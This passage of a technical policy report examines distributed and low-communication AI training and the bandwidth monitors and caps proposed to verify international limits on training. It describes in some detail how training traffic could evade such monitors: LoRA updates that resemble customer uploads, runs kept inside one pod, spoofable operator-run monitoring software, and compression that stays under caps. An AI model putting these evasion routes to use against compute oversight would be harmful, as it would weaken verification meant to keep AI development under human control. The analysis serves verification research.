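An operator can also reduce the number of weights that training changes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to each chosen matrix. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices, like the low-rank messages in DiLoCoX. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, a correction of rank r needs r × (m + n) numbers. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has 67 million weights, but its rank-16 correction has only 262,144, or 0.4 percent as many.

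The following calculation is for LoRA applied to a 100-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 10,240. Each layer has four matrices of 10,240 × 10,240 and two of 10,240 × 40,960.

numbers per layer = 16 × [4 × (10,240 + 10,240) + 2 × (10,240 + 40,960)] ≈ 2.95 million

LoRA needs about 236 million numbers for all 80 layers, or 472 MB at 16 bits. A full set of gradients would be 200 GB, more than 400 times as much. If replicas exchanged LoRA gradients at every ten-second step, each would send an average of 47 MB per second, or 0.38 Gbit/s. LoRA alone therefore lowers the average rate about as much as DiLoCo with H = 100 and 4-bit values, and the replicas can still synchronize at every step.

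The saving is smaller for small models or high ranks. Li and colleagues give 139.5 MB for a rank-64 correction to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, about 4 percent of the full model. In an RL-style setup, they reduced the traffic further by having the trainer send compressed gradients instead of the new correction. Each worker then repeats the trainer's update on its own copy. The smallest messages were about 2.2 MB, or 1.6 percent of the correction's size. With these messages, the model solved 81.6 percent of a set of logic puzzles in at least one of four attempts, compared with 83.2 percent when the trainer sent everything. Each update used 128 answers of at most 2,048 tokens, or roughly 0.5 MB of text, so the weight traffic was only about four times the size of the text.

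LoRA is mainly a way to adapt an existing capable model. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which very low ranks were enough for some RL tasks but not for some cases of supervised fine-tuning or continued pretraining.

### What a monitor tuned to pretraining would record

A monitor tuned to pretraining looks for heavy two-way traffic that recurs between the same endpoints. Suppose it watches a pod, a group of chips with fast internal links and monitored or capped outside traffic. The pod's 128 chips generate answers for an RL run on the 100-billion-parameter model, with a new round every five minutes. At the inference speed that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume, the pod sends out about 2.6 MB of text per second, as it would if serving customers. The volume of incoming weight data depends on the method.

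| What the pod receives each round | Size | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| All weights at 16 bits | 200 GB | 670 MB per second |
| Changed weights only | 1.5 to 2.5 GB | 5 to 8 MB per second |
| LoRA correction of rank 16 | 0.47 GB | 1.6 MB per second |

The second row applies the reductions that Miahi and Belilovsky and Ruan and colleagues measured in much smaller models.

Full broadcasts would be easy to notice because they bring in about 260 times as much data as the text going out, whereas users send short requests or, at most, long documents. A monitor that counted incoming bytes would catch them, though one that looked only for balanced two-way exchanges would not. They resemble loading a model before inference, but a pod that serves customers may load a model once and use it for weeks, while this one would load a new version 288 times a day. Any exception for model loading would therefore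 have to limit how often it can happen.

The other two cases are much harder to detect. The changed weights arrive at two to three times the rate of the outgoing text, and the LoRA correction arrives at a lower rate than the text. Customers who submit long documents or large code files could easily produce as much incoming traffic. The regular arrival of similar-sized files might still reveal the run, but software updates and routine data transfers also follow schedules.

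Some training produces no recurring outside traffic because it fits inside one pod. Fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model with LoRA takes about 203 GB for the weights, the correction and the optimizer's running averages, which fits on three chips with 80 GB each before counting activations. Full fine-tuning needs at least 15 such chips, which is still well within a pod of 128. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, the pod could fully fine-tune the model on a billion tokens in a little over three hours. A pod that both generates answers and trains on them could also run RL without recurring outside traffic. A monitor outside the pod would see the model and the data arrive and perhaps the finished weights leave.

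The figures for these workloads come from engineers who wanted to make training faster. They measured message sizes and transfer times, but none tested whether an observer could tell an RL worker from a pod that serves customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who built a prototype bandwidth monitor, left both RL and LoRA for later work. Settling the question would require recording the encrypted traffic of both kinds of pod over many rounds, including the return traffic of mixture-of-experts models and the document uploads of real customers.

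## What multi-site runs have achieved, and how far they are from the frontier

Much of the evidence on low-communication training comes from small models, simulations and deliberately slowed links. Since 2024, several groups have also trained models with billions of parameters across real sites. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) documents the first such run with 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B, which finished in early 2026, is the largest such run with a full report. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-2026 run in which the company Pluralis Research trained a smaller model partly on contributors' own graphics cards.

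Most figures in this table are company claims, because the organizations that trained the models also wrote the reports.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Sites | Link speed | Exchange interval | Time computing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Oct–Nov 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 8 data centers on 3 continents | 0.5–4 Gbit/s | 100 steps (38 minutes) | 83–96% | Jaghouar and colleagues, Prime Intellect |
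| Consilience (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Machines on the internet | – | Every step | – | Lidin and colleagues, a competitor |
| DiLoCoX-107B | June 2025 | 107 billion | – | – | 20 machines on a slowed network | 1 Gbit/s | 125 steps at first | – | Qi and colleagues, China Mobile and Zero Gravity Labs |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 participants at a time | 500 Mbit/s down, 110 Mbit/s up | 30 steps (20 minutes) | 94.5% | Lidin and colleagues, Covenant AI |
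| Decoupled DiLoCo | April 2026 | 12 billion | – | – | 4 US regions | 2–5 Gbit/s | 24 steps, one fragment at each | About as fast as one site | *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 contributors at a time, plus Pluralis | At least 200 Mbit/s | 20 steps, 5% of weights | 63% of a single cluster's efficiency | Avraham and colleagues, Pluralis |
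| Core Automation | Reported Nov 2026 | 32 billion | – | – | Sites 9,000 miles apart | 25 Gbit/s | – | – | Unconfirmed claim |

In the operations column, the figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B assume the usual six operations per parameter per token, while Pluralis measured its own. The computing-time column mixes different measures. For INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, it gives the share of time the chips were not waiting for an exchange. Pluralis instead measured how much text its run processed relative to the theoretical speed of its chips, and compared that with the same ratio for a single cluster. This measure is stricter because it also counts time the chips waste between exchanges.

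The largest model in the table, DiLoCoX-107B, is weak evidence that such training works at scale, because Qi and colleagues trained it only partially, as the newsletter Import AI (2025) pointed out.

Core Automation's run covers the greatest distance, but distance is a minor obstacle. Light takes about 70 milliseconds to travel through 9,000 miles of fibre, which hardly matters if exchanges are minutes apart. Link capacity matters more. At 25 Gbit/s, sending 16-bit gradients for 32 billion parameters takes about 20 seconds. With ten-second steps, chips that waited for an exchange after every step would be idle two-thirds of the time, compared with about 2 percent if they exchanged every 100 steps (H = 100). The reported distance and link speed don't indicate how much computation the run used or how good the model was.

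A large run can still produce a poor model. Consilience has four times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 and was trained on slightly more text, yet it did worse on all seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues used. It scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about what guessing would give. The model came from the first run of an unfinished project, so the result may be weak evidence about DeMo, the training method it used.

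Nous Research has also used its network for the easier job of improving an existing model. According to its *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the company took a 36-billion-parameter base model and did all further training over the open internet with DisTrO. The company says the result nearly matches its earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

### INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1 was Prime Intellect's attempt to scale up *OpenDiLoCo*, an earlier experiment across three countries in which the chips spent 90 to 95 percent of their time computing. Thirty contributors supplied servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Every server held a full copy of the model. The run lasted 42 days and grew from four servers to a maximum of 14, or 112 chips.

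Each replica took 100 inner steps over 38 minutes, then exchanged pseudo-gradients in a ring. To reduce each value to 8 bits, the sender sorted the values into 256 equal ranges and sent each value's range number. The receiver added the values at 32 bits, as in Streaming DiLoCo. A ring runs at the speed of its slowest link, so a background program kept measuring the connections and searched for the server order that made this link as fast as possible.

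The time an exchange took depended heavily on geography.

| Location of the servers | Median exchange | Time computing | Share of theoretical chip speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange, for comparison | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| Three continents | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

Some exchanges across three continents took twice as long as the median. With 14 replicas, each would send about 18.6 GB per exchange, or about 320 Mbit/s during the exchange and 54 Mbit/s averaged over the whole cycle. An ordinary business connection can carry that. Each server also sent a short signal every two seconds to show that it was still running, so there was some traffic even between exchanges.

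Servers joining and leaving caused more trouble than the slow links. When a server joined, the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the model. Jaghouar and colleagues tried letting new servers catch up in the background instead, but saw small jumps in the loss. After four of 12 servers dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

The finished model was about as good as small open models from 2023. On MMLU it scored 37.5, compared with 35.1 for Meta's original LLaMA-7B and 46.9 for LLaMA-13B, which trained on the same number of tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3 and the two LLaMA models scored 78.2 and 81.1. These models learned from different data, and Prime Intellect did not train a second copy in one data center, so the scores can't isolate the effect of DiLoCo. In a more favourable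 comparison, Epoch AI's index of general capability would put INTELLECT-1 level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that took a similar amount of computation. That suggests distributed training reduced the model's capability relatively little, though a single comparison between such different models can't establish this.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 and was open to anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Each round used updates from at most 20 participants, with an average of 16.9. At least 70 participants took part at some point in the run.

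An open run needs a defence against bad updates. A validator program applied participants' updates to the model, measured whether the loss fell on a small sample of text, and ranked the participants by the result. It also checked that each update helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, which made it harder to copy someone else's work. The Bittensor blockchain coordinated the participants, who earned rewards for useful updates.

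In each round, every participant trained for 20 minutes, compressed its pseudo-gradient with SparseLoCo and uploaded it to cloud storage. The validator chose which updates to use, and every participant downloaded them. This exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. With the average number of participants, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 80 days.

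The reported connection speeds are too slow for these times if each speed is the total for a participant. After the 146-fold compression, an update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB. Uploading it at 110 Mbit/s would take more than two minutes, and downloading 19 others at 500 Mbit/s would take about ten. The 70-second exchange fits if each of a participant's eight chips had its own connection at those speeds, which would give the participant roughly 4 Gbit/s down and 0.9 Gbit/s up. With 20 participants, each would upload about 134 GB a day and download about 2.5 TB.

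Lidin and colleagues compared the model with K2, an open research model, and Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. Both are similar in size to the model and were trained in ordinary clusters.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Operations | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
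| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B beat Llama-2-70B on two of the seven tests in the full comparison, with a little over half the computation. Better data may explain some of this. The last stage of Covenant-72B's training included instructions, mathematics and code, which could have raised its MMLU score without making up for its losses on other tests. Still, a model trained over the internet in 2026 came close to matching one that a large company had trained in 2023.

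Covenant-72B also responded normally to fine-tuning, unlike the DiLoCo model in the nanochat experiment. Covenant AI trained its base model further on about 15 billion tokens of conversations and exercises. The resulting chat model scored 26.3 on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 10.7 for the chat version of Llama-2-70B. It did worse on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (55.0 compared with 63.2). Such mixed results are to be expected when models are trained on different data.

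### Pluralis-8B and the memory limit

In both INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, every participant had to hold the whole model. Pluralis avoided this by dividing its model into seven pipeline stages. A contributor's machine held only one of the five middle stages, so a graphics card with 24 GB of memory was enough.

Pluralis sent activations and their gradients over the internet at every step, restricting these values so that it could represent them with a hundredth as many numbers. Machines holding the same stage averaged a random 5 percent of their weights every 20 steps while training continued. The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second and was 63 percent as efficient as a cluster of H100 chips.

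Splitting the model lets smaller machines take part, but it produces different traffic from DiLoCo. If 16 machines share a middle stage, each sends roughly 17 to 35 Mbit/s of activations and gradients, depending on whether the values have 16 or 32 bits. The flow is nearly continuous, without DiLoCo's long gaps between exchanges.

Pluralis itself supplied most of the run's computing power at first. A Pluralis dashboard from 19 May 2026 attributes 92 percent to the company and 8 percent to contributors. The run then reached its limit of about 60 contributors, but Pluralis kept 44 machines of its own and ran the first and last stages alone. Over the 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, joining a total of 669 times and leaving 607 times. Avraham and colleagues report that the loss stayed close to that of a centralized run. In separate tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training suffered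 only when fewer than about 85 percent of machines took part in the averaging.

Training stopped after 60,000 steps of a schedule designed for 154,900, so the model's final loss is probably higher than it would have been after a full run. Pluralis has trained models of similar size before and since, but on much less text. Its *What is Agora?* lists a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained on 36.6 billion tokens in September 2025, and a 13-billion-parameter systems test that used 62.4 billion a year later.

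### The gap in computation

The largest published estimate of training compute for a single model is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI implies this figure when it describes a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations as 100 times larger.

5 × 10²⁶ / 4.8 × 10²³ ≈ 1,000

Covenant-72B therefore used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4. At the same speed, its participants would need well over 200 years to match Grok 4. Grok 4 used about 8,000 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 and about 16,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B. The gap to the frontier is probably wider by now, because Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and developers do not have to publish the size of newer runs.

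In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that internet training would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years if both kept growing at their recent rates. The largest internet runs had grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20-fold per year, while the largest frontier runs were growing fivefold per year. Epoch AI doubted that both rates would continue, because the participants in internet runs would have to find enormous numbers of chips.

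To judge how many chips such a network could attract, it considered three comparisons:

- The world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centers held only about 300,000. Many chips elsewhere may sit idle, but a network could probably recruit only a fraction of them.
- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network that fast could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about as many as went into GPT-4's generation of models.
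- Bitcoin's participants own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would build an AI site of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

Epoch AI concluded from the last two that networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, use 50 to 5,000 times more computation. It expected this to allow three to six more years of rapid growth, but at 20-fold per year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. By then, a frontier growing fivefold per year would have reached about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, more than ten times the run that Bitcoin's money could support. On Epoch AI's assumptions, internet training would therefore reach its limit before it caught up with the frontier.

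Its starting point may also be too high. Epoch AI estimated the useful speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. Lidin and colleagues later published batch sizes and timings that imply about 8 × 10¹⁶ with 20 participants, nearly 4,000 times slower than the data center. Folding@home was 30 times faster than this lower figure, which fits Epoch AI's claim that networks could grow at least 30-fold.

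### Is the gap closing?

The best argument that the gap will close is that bandwidth has not yet been the limit. INTELLECT-1 used only 8-bit values and a moderate interval between exchanges. Epoch AI calculates that sending a quarter of the values at 4 bits would allow a model eight times larger over the same links. Larger models also need more text, so training one that size would take about 64 times as much computation. Streaming the exchange could allow roughly another fourfold increase. Covenant-72B supports part of this argument, since it was seven times larger than INTELLECT-1 and its chips spent less time waiting.

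Reinforcement learning also suits distributed training, because chips that are generating answers don't need to exchange gradients. If frontier developers spend a growing share of their computation on generating answers, more of their work will suit scattered chips.

Recent runs don't show the 20-fold growth, however. Between INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, the largest run with a detailed report grew eightfold, or about fivefold per year, the same rate as the frontier. Epoch AI's range for the largest internet runs of 2025 goes up to 6 × 10²³ operations, and if the top of that range is right, Covenant-72B was no increase. Pluralis-8B came later and was much smaller. If internet runs grew tenfold per year and frontier runs fivefold, closing a thousandfold gap would take ten years, and at equal rates the gap would never close. A few runs can't establish a trend,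 but the 20-fold rate also depends heavily on the tiny size of the first projects.

Recruitment is another constraint. Pluralis received more than 3 million requests to join its run, but they came from only 612 IP addresses. It rejected most of the requests because the run was full, so the run could have grown somewhat larger, but not nearly a thousandfold. Covenant AI had to extend its training schedule because participation was lower than planned.

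Memory limits who can take part in a larger run. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, every DiLoCo replica would need at least 300 chips with 80 GB of memory each. Pluralis's approach avoids this requirement, but its run trained a model more than 200 times smaller than Behemoth and was less than two-thirds as efficient as a single cluster.

Adding replicas also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that going from one replica to eight is like losing a third of the computation, and extrapolates that 10,000 replicas would need six times as much computation as a centralized run. This could be optimistic, because Horoi and colleagues measured a larger penalty with only 128 replicas of a small model. That penalty was equivalent to making the model six times smaller, which corresponds to losing more than 95 percent of the computation, since a smaller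 model also needs less training text. The penalty is smaller for larger models, but nobody has measured it for thousands of replicas at the scale of Covenant-72B.

Covenant-72B's design would also become impractical at Grok 4's scale because each participant would have too much data to download. Matching Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 14,400 participants of the same size as Covenant-72B's. If each downloaded every other participant's 2 GB update, it would receive 28 TB per round, which takes nearly 16 hours at 4 Gbit/s. A network could reduce this by combining the updates before participants download them, or by using 20 participants with about 5,800 B200 chips each. But each of those 20 would need a large data center, and far fewer organizations own one than own a single server.

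The evidence therefore suggests that training runs on volunteers' machines will stay behind the frontier for at least several years. The evidence is much weaker for a company or government that owns several large sites, because it does not need to recruit volunteers and can give each replica thousands of chips.

### Large developers and fast private links

Large developers already train across sites, but they mostly pay for faster links instead of reducing the traffic. In 2025, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model, on about 3,000 chips split between two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. The run was more than 96 percent as fast as one in a single data center. One set of 16-bit gradients for this model is 680 GB, so exchanging it every ten seconds would take over 500 Gbit/s, about 10,000 times the average rate of an INTELLECT-1 server.

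Most sites that work together are closer than that. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between neighbouring data center buildings, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis reports that Google is also connecting a group of sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, with high-capacity fibre. Three of them are about 15 miles apart, and another is about 50 miles away. Network suppliers now sell equipment for linking sites as "scale-across", and Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are all developing it.

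One supplier, DriveNets (2026), claims to have connected two groups of chips 52 miles apart at 111 Tbit/s, nearly 30,000 times the speed of the fastest links in INTELLECT-1. The company describes the traffic as a few extremely large flows that arrive in synchronized bursts, so the signature of data-parallel training now appears on lines between cities.

Epoch AI worked out what a much larger multi-site run would involve. Its hypothetical run would use 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the sites, which would train a 72-trillion-parameter model for about 100 days.

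1. The largest useful batch is about 1.1 billion tokens, judging by how this limit has grown with the amount of training text. A run on 2,000 trillion tokens then has 1.8 million steps of about five seconds each.
2. If the chips do nothing during exchanges and the exchanges may add at most 5 percent to the training time, each one has to finish within 250 milliseconds.
3. Signals need about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending a full set of 16-bit gradients in most of the remaining time takes a link of 6 petabits per second (6 million Gbit/s) between neighbouring sites.

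This is 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates the fibre and switches would cost only about $410 million. The data centers would cost around $90 billion without the chips, so the network adds less than 1 percent. The estimate assumes that chips reach 30 percent of their theoretical speed and that the operator can get permission to lay cables through many states. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites as long as they can get enough power, and to spread their largest runs across several sites only at around 10 gigawatts.

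The low price of fibre gives large developers little reason to adopt DiLoCo for its bandwidth savings. In Epoch AI's example, losing even 1 percent of the computing power to DiLoCo would cost more than the network. Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo partly for another benefit, resistance to hardware failures.

In Epoch AI's example, each site would send its neighbour about 230 Tbit/s on average. Exchanging 4-bit values at H = 100 would reduce this 400-fold, but the model is so large that the average would still be nearly 600 Gbit/s.

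## Monitoring and bandwidth caps inside declared data centers

A verifier at a declared data center, one whose owner has reported it and allows monitoring, can measure traffic at the edge of each pod, before it mixes with other traffic. An observer outside the data center has to pick a training run out of the mixed traffic. The verifier can also cap bandwidth, which limits how much data may enter or leave each pod per second. A low enough cap makes a prohibited training run too slow to be worth attempting, even if no one recognises it.

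The argument for caps has three premises:

1. Permitted inference needs little traffic between pods.
2. Prohibited training needs much more, even with the best low-communication methods.
3. The verifier sees every link that leaves a pod.

A bandwidth cap has to be high enough to allow inference but too low to allow training. The range of caps that meet both conditions has been shrinking, because faster inference produces more traffic and newer training methods send less.

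### From Fixed Set to caps on existing chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit the idea to *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (January 2024), a working paper from RAND, an American research organization. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues called it Fixed Set, meaning a small set of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to connect to other chips. According to RAND's summary, which Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* reproduces, they wanted technical features that could exempt some advanced chips from US export controls.

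A manufacturer would have to build a Fixed Set into new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adapts the idea to chips already in use. The operator groups the chips into pods of, for example, 128 and installs network equipment with a physical switch that limits speeds to either the normal 400 Gbit/s or so, or about 1 Mbit/s. Inspectors and security cameras can check the switch without seeing any code, model weights or data. Developing this equipment would take less than two years, by the paper's estimate. The verifier could later loosen the cap if large training runs became acceptable, but a country that left the agreement could remove it just as easily.

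The calculation behind the 1 Mbit/s cap starts from the 131 GB per second that Llama 3.1 405B needs in ordinary training. The proposal assumes that low-communication methods could make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. Each pod would then send 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB per second. A cap of 1 Mbit/s (125 KB per second) would make even this run about 100 times slower, which the proposal treats as a strong deterrent.

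The assumption of a 10,000-fold reduction was cautious, since Covenant-72B reduced its uploads about 2,200-fold on the common scale used earlier. The proposal also checked the cap against pipeline parallelism between pods. At 1 Mbit/s, a very deep and narrow model could process only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if activations were 100 times smaller, compared with about 2.6 million in Llama's training.

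Some operators already use similar limits for a different purpose. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth as a security measure, to slow the theft of a model's weights. Preventing theft requires a tighter cap than preventing training, however. Slowing every gradient exchange to ten hours may be enough to stop a training run, but a thief who needs ten hours to copy the weights can still steal them.

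### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a bandwidth monitor to test whether it works on real chips. They used two servers, each with two A100 chips, joined by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. A small program on each server reported its traffic counters to a database every 15 seconds. One alert went off when traffic exceeded 1 MB per second, and another when total traffic reached 2 GB in an hour.

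| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B or a 3.7-billion-parameter Mixtral model, synchronizing at every step | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| Training Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo at H = 500 | Spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second, with nothing in between |
| Answering text requests with Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB per second |
| Generating one image every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 KB per second |
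| Generating five-second videos | Below 1 MB per second, with long gaps |

Ordinary training therefore produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text inference. The set-up exaggerated the gap somewhat, because the training runs spread each model's parameters over both servers, which adds traffic, while the text model ran on a single server. But such details change the ratio by perhaps only a factor of two.

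DiLoCo cut the total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still detected the run by its spikes. The byte count would also have detected it, because one uncompressed exchange for a model of this size is at least 16 GB, eight times the hourly allowance. At that size, 100 GB allows at most about six exchanges, a small sample for judging how regular the spikes are. The link could carry 12.5 GB per second, so the recorded spikes were probably averages of shorter, faster bursts.

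Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither compressed nor streaming exchanges. Streaming would remove the spikes, but the reported totals suggest that the run would still have exceeded the threshold. At 2 GB per second, the baseline would take about 5,000 seconds to send 10 TB. If the DiLoCo run took as long, it averaged 20 MB per second, 20 times the threshold. Sending 4-bit values would lower this to between 2.5 and 5 MB per second, depending on the original precision. The prototype provides no evidence about the strongest forms of compression, which reduce traffic much further.

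The image test is less reassuring than Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest. They conclude that it eases the concern that generating images might exceed a cap, since traffic stayed below 1 MB per second. But the servers produced only one image every two seconds. At twice that speed, the peaks would exceed the threshold, and even at the tested speed, an hour at 700 KB per second would total 2.5 GB and set off the second alert. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more cautious, suggesting that many pods be kept text-only and the others watched more closely.

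Loading a model at a practical speed also exceeds the limit. Llama 2 70B takes up 140 GB at 16 bits, so loading it at 1 MB per second would take 39 hours. Under the 1 Mbit/s cap, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. The operator therefore needs an exception, such as a period of full bandwidth every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a stricter alternative, in which the operator first puts the weights on a server that the verifier trusts. The server checks that the model is permitted and then sends it to the pod.

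The monitor took little work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a similar one would cost an engineering team a couple of person-weeks. Another team, Amodo, built a bandwidth limiter for individual server trays at about the same time, using separate network processors. But the prototype has serious limitations, most of which Sarbakysh and Moskvin list themselves:

- It used four chips and small models, while a production service may spread one model over dozens of chips in many servers.
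- The monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could falsify the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable".
- It watched only the main network card and the connections inside each server. A complete monitor would cover every network card and the separate networks that engineers use to manage the machines.
- Readings 15 seconds apart can miss short bursts, which is why Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the hourly byte count more reliable than the rate alert.
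- It did not include reinforcement learning, LoRA, research experiments or work unrelated to AI, such as weather simulation.

The prototype is good evidence that a simple monitor can distinguish ordinary data-parallel training and uncompressed DiLoCo from light inference when the operator is honest. It was not designed to show whether the monitor would work on a busy production cluster or against a determined government.

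### How much traffic inference needs

Published estimates of inference traffic vary greatly, even for groups of chips of similar size. The lowest comes from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verification methods. In late 2025, Google had chips equivalent to about 3 million H100s and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. That is roughly 6,000 tokens, or about 20 KB of text, per second for every 100 chips. The highest comes from *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, an August 2026 design by Lucid Computing, a company that builds verification products. Lucid calculated how much a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips could read and write if it ran a very large model at full speed.

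| Estimate | Chips | Workload | Traffic per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | About 100 | Google's average text input | 20 KB |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 128 | Llama 3.1 405B reading text | 85 KB |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 72 | DeepSeek-R1 at 10,000 tokens per second per chip | 1.4 MB |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | Text at full speed, with encryption and formatting | 5–6 MB |
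| Lucid Computing | 72 | Requests with many images | 30–60 MB |

The text estimates alone differ by a factor of about 300. Much of the difference comes from whether they assume average or maximum load. Google's figure includes chips that were idle or doing other work, so a busy rack would need more. Newer chips also process far more text. A verifier has to set the cap for busy pods, because otherwise customers would wait longest when demand is highest.

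The prototype's alert goes off at 1 MB per second, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip group would send 1.4 MB per second. The threshold suited a four-chip cluster, and they say it is specific to that set-up. At the same speed per chip, a pod of 128 chips would send 2.6 MB per second, so a cap of 1 MB per second would hold it to about 40 percent of its capacity. Compressing the text before it leaves the pod could let the pod send more text under the same cap. Their procedure also lets an operator negotiate a higher limit by showing that its services need one, although every increase leaves more bandwidth that could be used for training.

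*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives the tightest proposed cap as 100 KB per second in the text but as 100 Kb (kilobits) per second, an eighth as much, in a summary table. The essay probably means 100 KB per second. The lower figure equals 12.5 KB per second, less than the 20 KB that the essay's calculation gives for average input, so a rack limited to that speed couldn't handle even Google's average load.

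### How much each cap would slow training

Suppose each pod of 128 chips holds one replica of the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. Each pod then sends 160 Gbit/s in ordinary training, 0.4 Gbit/s with 4-bit DiLoCo at H = 100, and about 22 Mbit/s with Covenant-72B's compression at the same interval. The table shows how many times slower each proposed cap would make the run, if the chips can compute while they send.

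| Cap in each direction | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, 4-bit values | DiLoCo, strongest compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kbit/s | 1.6 million | 4,000 | 220 |
| 100 KB per second (800 kbit/s) | 200,000 | 500 | 27 |
| 1 MB per second (8 Mbit/s) | 20,000 | 50 | 2.7 |
| 1 Gbit/s | 160 | No slowdown | No slowdown |

Every cap would seriously hinder ordinary training. Against the strongest published compression, only the 100 kbit/s cap would slow training by the factor of 100 that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* aims for, and that cap is too tight for normal inference. With the same compression, the 1 MB cap would only stretch a three-month run to about eight months, which might not deter a government that badly wanted the model.

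In this example, a busy pod of 128 chips running inference sends about 21 Mbit/s of text at the speed Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume, and the most compressed training run sends 22 Mbit/s. If the strongest compression worked without loss, no limit on outgoing traffic could permit the inference and block the training.

It probably would not, since a small model trained with similar settings was clearly worse than one trained the ordinary way, and Covenant-72B exchanged data more often. Incoming traffic would also be a bottleneck. If each of 20 replicas downloaded the messages from all the others, a 1 MB cap on incoming data would make the run about 50 times slower. How much protection this gives depends on how the replicas combine their updates, but this is a strong reason to cap both incoming and outgoing traffic.

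The caps also work better against larger models, because the size of an exchange grows with the number of parameters. In the calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, training still needed 13.1 MB per second after a 10,000-fold reduction, so the cap of 1 MB per second would slow it 13-fold. Frontier models are probably several times larger. The caps are less effective against models below the frontier, which matters if an agreement is meant to cover them.

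*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that such limits may bring modest near-term benefits but will lose value as distributed training improves. It recommends them only alongside measures that track total computation. The figures above support this for limits that rely on bandwidth alone.

### Lucid's design and the memory of a pod

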